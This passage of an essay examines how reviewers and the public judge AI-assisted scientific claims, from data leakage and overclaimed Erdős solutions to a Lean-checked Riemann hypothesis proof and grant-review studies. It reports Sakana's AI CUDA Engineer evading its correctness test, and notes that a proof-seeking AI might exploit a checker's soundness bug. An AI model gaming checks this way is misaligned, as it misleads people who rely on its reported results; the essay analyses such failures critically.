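Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the corrected scores are a poor estimate of how well random forests could predict wars, because 95 per cent of the test's values were missing. But the correction removed the evidence that machine learning was better. The 2018 reply came too early to address the leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan thank Muchlinski for a helpful response to their draft but don't report whether he agreed.

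A reviewer could not have found any of these errors by reading the papers. The same is true of many other cases of leakage, though some are obvious once pointed out. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it, and another tested a model on tissue images from the same patients whose images it was trained on. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews by other researchers that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan also maintain a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

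### A hundredfold speed-up

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes and refines small programs for graphics chips. *Hackster*'s *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's claim that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones.

Outside users soon failed to reproduce the gains. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Sakana acknowledged that a fault in its evaluation had let the system avoid the correctness test in a number of cases. Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 401* that the system had "marked its own homework". Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said that the real improvement was nearer to 10 to 100 per cent on preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana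 CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a report in Nikkei Asia. That would make the programs at most about twice as fast.

The measured speeds were wrong, the same kind of failure as in the civil-war studies. The correction took days because anyone with the programs and a suitable chip could time them, whereas finding the fault in the civil-war data meant rerunning someone else's analysis.

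### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said they had all been open for decades.

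Thomas Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to The Decoder, he explained that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, deleted his own post and said that people had misunderstood it. The psychologist Gary Marcus did not believe this explanation, and said that 100,000 people had viewed the post by the time Bubeck deleted it.

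The solutions were correct but not new. The people who gave them too much credit worked for the company, and some were accomplished mathematicians. "Found" can mean either "discovered" or "looked up", and someone who expects a breakthrough will tend to read it as "discovered".

Some critics then gave the model too little credit. Olson wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that it had "simply scraped answers off the internet". But Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganised sources, and mathematicians have wasted effort on ones that others had already solved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke described the achievement more accurately in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), listing ten problems for which GPT-5 had located published solutions and ten more for which it had found partial progress.

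The same mistake soon happened again. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to produce a proof for Problem 333. On Christmas morning Barreto posted it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, another AI success, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

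Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. Ten days after his Christmas post, he and Price had a proof of Problem 728, a minor problem that could be solved with known methods. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. No search can completely confirm that a proof is new, because a single overlooked paper could show that it isn't.

### New materials

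Chemists had a similar argument over two papers that *Nature* published in November 2023. In one, DeepMind researchers reported that the machine-learning system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. DeepMind described this as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. In the other, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

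A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the lab had made no new materials. They thought the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was often poor, and they found that about two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably already known. The predictions had given each element its own positions in the crystal, but in the known compounds different elements share positions at random.

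Ceder replied that a person could have analysed the samples better, but that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. A robot that can plan and carry out dozens of syntheses is an achievement even if every product is already known, but in that case the headlines were wrong to say it had discovered 41 new materials.

The objection to GNoME was mostly about whether its predictions mattered. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who study materials at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained scarce radioactive elements. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted structures. That is good evidence that GNoME can predict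 which crystals are stable, but it doesn't show that the crystals are useful, which was Cheetham and Seshadri's concern.

### The unit-distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The company's mathematical announcements therefore had some value, despite the episode of October 2025.

The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if we place n points on a plane. Erdős thought that this number could grow only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. More precisely, for any fixed ε above zero, it should stay below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more than n^(1 + δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Its construction used algebraic number theory, a distant subject that nobody had successfully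 applied to the problem before.

OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians assessed it. Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman called it "an intimidating construction". Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, was also among the nine and praised the work.

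These mathematicians knew the field and could follow the proof, and they also presented a simpler version of it. OpenAI released their assessment with its own announcement, so the assessment was less independent than an ordinary review. But other mathematicians could read the proof too, and they substantially improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products, whereas AM had inspired very little work of this kind.

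A careful reader could have seen at the time that the May announcement was better supported than the October one. The evidence in October was a few social media posts, while in May it was a complete proof with signed opinions from people competent to judge it.

The proof settled whether the result was correct, and specialists' reactions left little doubt that it was new and important. Evaluators had less evidence about the method and about what the model could do next, because OpenAI had not released the model. Later results gave them more evidence on the second point. In July a publicly available OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, quotes Tao as saying that Fable was "highly unlikely" to have found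 its counterexample by brute force.

The successes were real but rare. The best model had a 3 per cent success rate in Adamczewski and Bloom's test of Erdős problems. At that rate, they estimated that a solution costs about $10,000, which may be modest for an important problem.

Other AI results have survived serious doubt. In 2016 professional commentators thought one of AlphaGo's moves against the Go champion Lee Sedol was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold did so well in a contest to predict protein shapes that the organisers worried it might be cheating, *Science* reported. The biologist Andrei Lupas set it a protein whose structure nobody knew, so the answer could not have leaked. His laboratory had failed to work out the structure for ten years, and AlphaFold's prediction let his team make sense of their X-ray data within half an hour.

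A fair judgement of AI can also go out of date. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the models of the time could solve problems at about contest level, though he thought people could get more out of them with some work. The unit-distance result came four months later.

### How often the credit is undeserved

As with AM, people know about these cases because the cases failed in public or were famous, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Estimating one requires choosing a set of results by a fixed rule and examining all of them.

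Some of the reviews on Princeton's list did this. Twenty of the 41 give both the number of papers they examined and the number with leakage. Added together, they found it in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 per cent. The rates vary enormously:

| Field and year of review | Papers examined | Papers with leakage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |
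| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

The overall figure is not the error rate of machine learning, because the list includes only reviews that found problems, and researchers are more likely to review a field if they already suspect problems there. But most reviewers read the papers without checking the code, so they will have missed some leakage. A paper with leakage may also have reached a true conclusion. Still, these faults were probably common enough in several fields for an evaluator to expect them.

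Kapoor and Narayanan's own review of civil-war research is smaller but more revealing. They searched for papers from 2016 to May 2021 and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. They found leakage in four, a third of the total. But these were exactly the four that claimed machine learning was better than logistic regression. If a new method has little real advantage, the papers that report a large one will mostly be those in which something went wrong. An evaluator who reads only the most impressive papers in such a field will therefore meet a much higher error rate than the field's average. (Four papers are too few to estimate how much higher.)

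In mathematics, the best counts are of how many results were new. In January 2026 a team led by DeepMind reported that it had run a system on 700 Erdős problems listed as open and settled 13 of them. Most of the 13 had already been solved. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine old ones that the system found in the literature, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, counts five new and eight old.

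The survey also tallied a wiki of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to June 2026. For 57 problems, an AI had worked with little human help and nobody had identified a comparable earlier result. For another 24, someone had found one afterwards. So roughly three in ten results that at first seemed plausibly new turned out not to be. This figure is very rough because contributors chose what to list, the categories can overlap, and the entries include partial and incorrect solutions.

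Most claims have had no such scrutiny. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used a language model to go through 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. Among the papers where AI had made a substantive contribution, they found 717 entries for named open problems and classed 510 as fully resolved. They relied on the papers' descriptions of their results, and nobody checked the mathematics for the survey.

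OpenAI's large release of October 2026 shows how premature such counts can be. The company posed about 4,000 problems to its models and had published a selection of the output, 719 manuscripts, by 12 October. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because they all relied on the same construction, which contained a sign error. There may have been other errors that nobody had found by then.

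## Computer-checked proofs that no one yet understands

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no computer-checked proofs. Formal verification means writing a proof in a language that lets a small program check every step. It would have exposed the sign error, a kind of mistake that several human readers can miss. It can also give people who cannot follow any of a proof a very good reason to believe it.

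The most extreme example so far is Levent Alpöge and Claude's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was 17 million lines long. A day after its release, the people who check such proofs had full confidence in it, although nobody, including Alpöge, understood all of it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge and Claude used Lean, a language that dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Microsoft developed it to verify that software would work as intended, and mathematicians soon adopted it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

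In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. A proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. One example is the claim that if a whole number n is even, then n² is even. The program receives a number k for which n = 2k and must return a number m for which n² = 2m, along with a proof of that equation. The correct m is 2k², because (2k)² = 4k² = 2(2k²). Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step, would reject a program that used m = k² instead, because the equation would not follow.

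Mathematicians rarely write out every step of a proof. They use commands called tactics, which search for the routine steps. A tactic may be badly written, and an AI may choose tactics by guessing, but neither makes the proof less reliable, because the kernel checks the finished steps.

Someone who believes a Lean-checked theorem therefore has to trust the kernel, the axioms (the assumptions accepted without proof) and the wording of the theorem, but not its author.

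The proof checker Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let a false proof through. Such bugs would matter less if people wrote all the proofs, because a mathematician is unlikely to hit one by accident and end up with a famous theorem. But an AI system trained to get proofs accepted may find one by searching for anything that passes. The main defence is to write the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, several times in different programming languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

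The axioms are easier to check. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, so someone could cheat by declaring the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then proving it in one line. The command "sorry" also lets an author leave a gap where a proof should be. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and this list includes any gaps. Mathematicians normally accept three axioms. Roughly, these are that two statements count as equal if each implies the other, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that objects become equal when a mathematician decides to treat them as equivalent.

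### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The wording of the theorem is the hardest of the three to check, because the kernel can't check whether it matches what the author meant. Some of Lean's conventions also differ from those of ordinary mathematics. In Lean, division has to return some value for every pair of numbers, so anything divided by zero is zero. Subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0.

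These conventions don't make Lean contradictory. The rule that (a/b) × b = a, for example, applies only when b is not zero, so nobody can use 1/0 = 0 to prove that 0 = 1. But they do change the meaning of some familiar formulas:

| Claim | In ordinary mathematics | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy c³ − b³ − a³ = 0 | False | True for natural numbers: a = b = c = 1 |
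| Some real number x satisfies 1/(x − 3) = 0 | False | True: x = 3 |
| For n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ | True for positive whole numbers | False for natural numbers: a = b = c = 0 |

In ordinary algebra, c³ − a³ − b³ = 0 is the same equation as a³ + b³ = c³, which has no solution in positive whole numbers by Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. So 1 − 1 − 1 is 0, and a = b = c = 1 is a solution. An AI could prove this in a line or two, and Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof. A careless press release could then describe it as a computer-checked counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

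The last row is an example from Xena, where Buzzard shows two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false because the natural numbers include 0. The lines compile, meaning Lean accepts them as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove them. This kind of mistake is fairly harmless unless someone is trying to disprove the theorem. It is worse to make a theorem easier by mistake, because the proof will succeed and nothing will look wrong.

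In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file stating the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional members of the list. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a mistake that added something extra to the list could still go undetected.

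The Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, is also hard to state in Lean. A version proposed for DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures takes over 10,000 lines, not counting Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Mathlib is more trustworthy than most AI-generated code because experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review it to make sure its definitions and theorems are "what a mathematician would expect", as Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* puts it.

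OpenAI's October release included Lean code for about 290 theorems, but in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard called the corollary impressive in itself, and OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. An evaluator who takes "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked this theorem" makes the mistake that Jing called standing substitution.

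### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to state. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns a complex number. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal version of this statement in Mathlib 20 months before anyone proved it. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but by convention Lean has to give it some value there, which happens to be about −0.98. A value of 0 would have created a spurious zero, so the formal statement excludes 1 as a precaution.

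On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code on his website. He had not published a readable proof, because the machine-generated draft was more than 250,000 pages long. Checking the code took about a day, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* had said it could take weeks.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all the files had compiled by 16:43 Universal Time on the first day. By about 18:17, Lean's kernel had rechecked every file. Nanoda, a kernel written independently in Rust, accepted the complete proof in less than 28 minutes.

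On 21 November, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same raw proof file. Between them, the community and Sutherland had checked for each of the likely faults:

| Possible fault | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is not really the Riemann hypothesis | Two independent tools compared it with Mathlib's statement | Exact match |
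| The proof uses an extra assumption | List of axioms behind the theorem | Only the three standard ones |
| Someone altered the library underneath | Comparison of 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| The kernel has a bug | Several kernels in different programming languages | All accepted the proof |
| Hidden code interferes with the checker | Checks on an exported copy that contains no runnable code | Accepted |

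Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, provide even stronger evidence because their programmers have formally proved that, if set theory is sound, neither can accept a false proof. This covers possible flaws in Lean's logic as well as bugs in the code.

The size of the proof hardly affected how much a person had to read to know what it proved. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, notes that the whole claim is in two files. One states the new propositions, and the other proves them and Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. The main result also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

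Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and published the scripts so anyone could repeat them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend and found no errors. Both Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their tests with Claude Code, a product of the company whose proof they were checking. The tests did not depend on Claude's opinion, because the kernels determined whether the proof was valid. Other people had also got the same results.

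A much shorter version appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that it had some 76,000 lines. The original, at 17 million lines, was more than 200 times longer. Alpöge had predicted that the proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". An evaluator impressed by the original's length was responding mostly to repetition and detours.

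### Alpöge's account of who did what

None of these checks could show who had the ideas, because the kernel's result would be the same whether Alpöge, Claude or someone else had written the code. The main evidence of who had them is Alpöge's own announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations could not have too many solutions. He constructed a function with a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at 2. A function of limited complexity can have only a limited number of zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for several of them, there can't be many solutions.

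Mathematicians use derivatives to find out how many times over a function is zero, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge says he and Claude found a substitute in a toy problem, and that he then led them to the right version of the real problem. The substitute was a long chain of theta lifts, which are transformations between families of highly symmetric functions. Claude worked out how long the chain should be, suggesting about √X links for a sum over prime powers up to X, or about a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge thought this alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

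He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote, he said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". His account is therefore good evidence of how the project started, but weaker evidence of how it ended.

He also works for Anthropic. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, reports that he found the proof just before the company's stock market debut and asked the chief executive whether he could announce it. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false. Crediting Claude with the hardest part reduces his own credit, which makes his account more believable. But it also advertises his employer's product, so evaluators would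 learn a lot from the complete record of his work with Claude.

Alessandro Maria Masullo may also deserve part of the credit. He had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Masullo says the draft is incomplete and still has problems. Mathematicians can read it but don't yet know whether it will work, so the only proof they are sure of is the computer-checked one, which they can't read.

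### What people understand so far

Outsiders began explaining Alpöge and Claude's proof almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into fourteen components. The last part of the argument is fairly easy to follow in outline.

Every zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the count of primes up to x. If the zero has real part β, the wave grows roughly like x^β. A zero with real part 0.6 would therefore eventually produce much larger swings than the hypothesis allows. The proof shows that, for any small ε above zero, a certain combination of sums over primes satisfies

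combined sum ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout some very long ranges, each running from a number Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. If ε is 0.01, the exponent is 0.59, and a wave that grew like x^0.6 would break the limit. A smaller ε rules out zeros closer to ½, and in the end it rules out every zero with a real part above ½. The other zeros in question come in pairs that mirror each other across ½, so there can't be any below it either.

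The hard part is explaining why the primes obey this limit, which involves the theta lifts and several other advanced theories. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that aims to be readable, in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces that bound to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code contains a complete proof, but nobody has yet translated the difficult half into a form that a number theorist could read and explain to a colleague.

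Even sorting the code by subject is difficult. The interactive map uses a program to label each file with its likely branch of mathematics, and these labels match a language model's only about half the time.

Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. This is a sensible way to study such a long proof, but the kernel does not check explanations written in English. An AI could write a clear but wrong explanation of a correct proof, and as Tao said, good writing is no longer much of a sign that the mathematics is right.

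### Truth and understanding

RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?* quotes James McKee of Royal Holloway, University of London, from *New Scientist* as saying that most mathematicians had believed or at least suspected that the hypothesis was true. So the check mainly confirmed something that few experts doubted.

That confirmation is still useful, because mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the generalised hypothesis, and McKee pointed out that these now become theorems. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was certain to be right only if the generalised hypothesis was true. Anyone can now rely on the test without understanding Alpöge and Claude's proof.

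But mathematicians hoped to get more than this from a proof. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI judged that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained either. Buzzard thought it might take time to find the right specialists to assess the argument.

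People had the same disagreement about an earlier computer proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought people still wanted to understand the proof, in addition to knowing that the theorem was true. Checking the proof in Lean would have removed any doubts about the theorem without giving people the understanding they wanted.

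In a 2024 essay, the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh imagined a machine that taught itself university mathematics and then became available to all mathematicians. He argued that mathematicians judge a theorem's importance partly by how hard it was to prove, so a machine that makes proofs easy would change what they think is worth proving. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has its reputation partly because so many people have failed to prove it.

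The same worry arose after OpenAI proved a case of the Hodge conjecture in October 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November that a number theorist said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. In September, 25 Fields medallists had issued a joint declaration on mathematics and AI. Tao (2026) announced the declaration with a link to an article in *The Economist* about mathematicians' anger at OpenAI's methods.

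Some of the argument is about access. In October a group of mathematicians wanted OpenAI to release a result that it had held back until the Lean version was complete. In a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), they argued that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". They saw no scientific reason for further delay once the formalisation was finished, and they did not think that waiting for Lean justified keeping the ideas from people who could have been studying them.

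The natural reply to these worries is that the check settles correctness now and people can understand the proof later. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof", and Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and "to write it properly". This order spares people the risk of wasting years on a wrong proof, because they already know that every step they struggle with is valid.

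Experience suggests that checking a proof by computer only sometimes helps people understand it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he was not completely sure of the argument. Half a year later they had verified the crucial part, and Scholze said the work had shown him what made the proof succeed. In that case, though, people wrote the Lean code and had to think through each step. People made less progress in understanding the proof of the four-colour theorem. By 1996 another team had simplified it and reduced the main list of cases from well over a thousand to 633, but they still needed a computer.

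Two weeks is far too short to tell which of these the Riemann proof will resemble. The reduction to 76,000 lines is a good sign, though a computer can shorten a proof without making it clearer.

Mathematicians can formally verify a proof and still understand it. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI to verify his own papers in Lean and improve his research. He starts with an argument he already knows and uses the check to find what he has missed. An author who works this way gives readers both an explanation and a very strong reason to believe it.

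### What the check leaves open

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. To win it, a proof verified in Lean would also have to be suitably published, wait at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. These rules leave time for people to work out who deserves the credit, which Lean's kernel can't determine.

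The check also doesn't show what Claude could do on other problems, though the choice of problem provides some evidence. Selective reporting is less of a worry than usual because sceptics and enthusiasts had both named the Riemann hypothesis as a test years earlier, so nobody can accuse Anthropic of picking it because it turned out to be easy. Forecasters had also underestimated AI. Professional-level forecasters put the chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay institute's problems by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

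It is less clear how far the success carries over to other subjects. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind it to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. *Understanding AI* suggests that the same systems could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views differ less than they seem to, because a wedding plan is hard to test before the wedding. Lenat's program AM did well at elementary mathematics partly because Lisp suited the subject. Claude may have a similar advantage in any subject where a program like Lean can immediately check whether a step is right.

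### Why other fields rarely have such a check

Lean can settle a mathematical question because definitions completely determine what the question means. Once mathematicians have defined the zeta function, they don't need to observe anything to find out where its zeros are. Whether a drug saves lives or a crystal will be useful depends on facts about the world, so a proof cannot replace the trial or the experiment.

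Software is the closest thing to an exception, since programmers can prove that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009 a team in Australia did this for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof still assumed that the hardware worked properly and that the specification described what users needed.

In the civil-war studies, a formal proof could have confirmed that the software filled the gaps in the data exactly as Muchlinski and his colleagues had instructed, but it would not have exposed the leakage unless someone had already thought to include a rule against it.

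## How reviewers, funders, investors and the public judge in practice

Most evaluators can't check a result with a tool like Lean, and grant reviewers have no result to check, because nobody has done the research yet. Grant review still provides some of the best evidence on how specialists' and outsiders' judgments differ, because the scores decide real funding and researchers can measure how close each reviewer's own work is to a proposal.

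### Harsher scores from specialists

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run within a real research grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals on diseases of the endocrine (hormone) system, each by a single author. The evaluators were 142 researchers at the school, who had published an average of about 100 papers each. Roughly a third had published on endocrine disease, another third had not, but had co-written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the subject.

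Each evaluator received 15 randomly assigned proposals and rated their likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or how anyone else had scored them. The average score was 5.7. Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had.

Boudreau and colleagues also measured distance more finely, by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own papers. After adjusting for differences in proposal quality and evaluator generosity, the most distant evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest ones did. That gap is about half the standard deviation of scores adjusted in the same way.

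Boudreau and colleagues think specialists gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work because any good scientist can see a proposal's merits, but only a specialist notices many of its flaws. If specialists had been marking down their rivals on purpose, the effect should have been especially strong for the closest proposals, or for close proposals that were also novel. It wasn't especially strong in either case.

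The outsiders gave higher scores, but we can't tell whether they were too generous, because nobody knows how good the proposals were. The specialists may have been too harsh, and the best evidence against this is indirect. If only the closest evaluators' scores had counted, proposals would have moved an average of 32 places in the ranking of 150. When Boudreau and colleagues removed some of the noise from the specialists' scores, their ranking of the best proposals became even less like everyone else's. This suggests that the specialists had noticed real differences between good proposals that other evaluators missed.

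A generous panel does no harm if it is equally generous to everyone. Generosity becomes a problem when specialists review one proposal and outsiders review a competing one, which can easily happen to work that falls between two fields.

### The penalty for novelty

The same experiment also found under-crediting. Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as novel if it combined keywords that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical research. Scores rose with novelty at first, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored poorly. A straight line fitted to the data puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel, but it describes the pattern poorly because scores rose and then fell.

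This result is less certain than the one about distance, because it comes from only 689 of the 2,130 scores and an experimenter can't make a proposal more novel without changing other things about it. Very novel research may also fail more often, in which case the low scores were fair.

The penalty for unusual proposals was about the same for specialists and non-specialists. An evaluator who doesn't know the field may therefore miss an unusual proposal's flaws but also mark it down for being strange. For the same reasons, an AI result with an unfamiliar method could get too much credit or too little.

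### When reviewers know the applicant

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research*, studied ordinary reviews, in which reviewers knew who the applicants were. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications with a median budget of $1.4 million. Reviewers scored each application's merit from 1 to 5 and rated their own expertise on a similar scale. The most expert reviewers were again the harshest, scoring applications 0.84 points worse than the least expert did.

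But expertise explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in scores. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same application was only 0.23, so an applicant's outcome depended much more on which reviewers were assigned than on how expert they were. Few reviewers were real outsiders, since 90 per cent rated their own expertise in or near the top category. Very confident reviewers may also both claim more expertise and give lower scores.

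*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, were more favourable to applicants they were close to. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes how she linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them.

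Good scientists get cited more, so they would do well even with unbiased reviewers. Li therefore compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones. In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as an extra quarter of a standard deviation in quality would have.

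Unlike the other two studies, Li's also measured the quality of applications, including rejected ones. NIH applicants often propose work that is nearly finished and publish it whether or not they get the grant. Li matched the titles of applications to papers that came out too soon for the money to have helped, and counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

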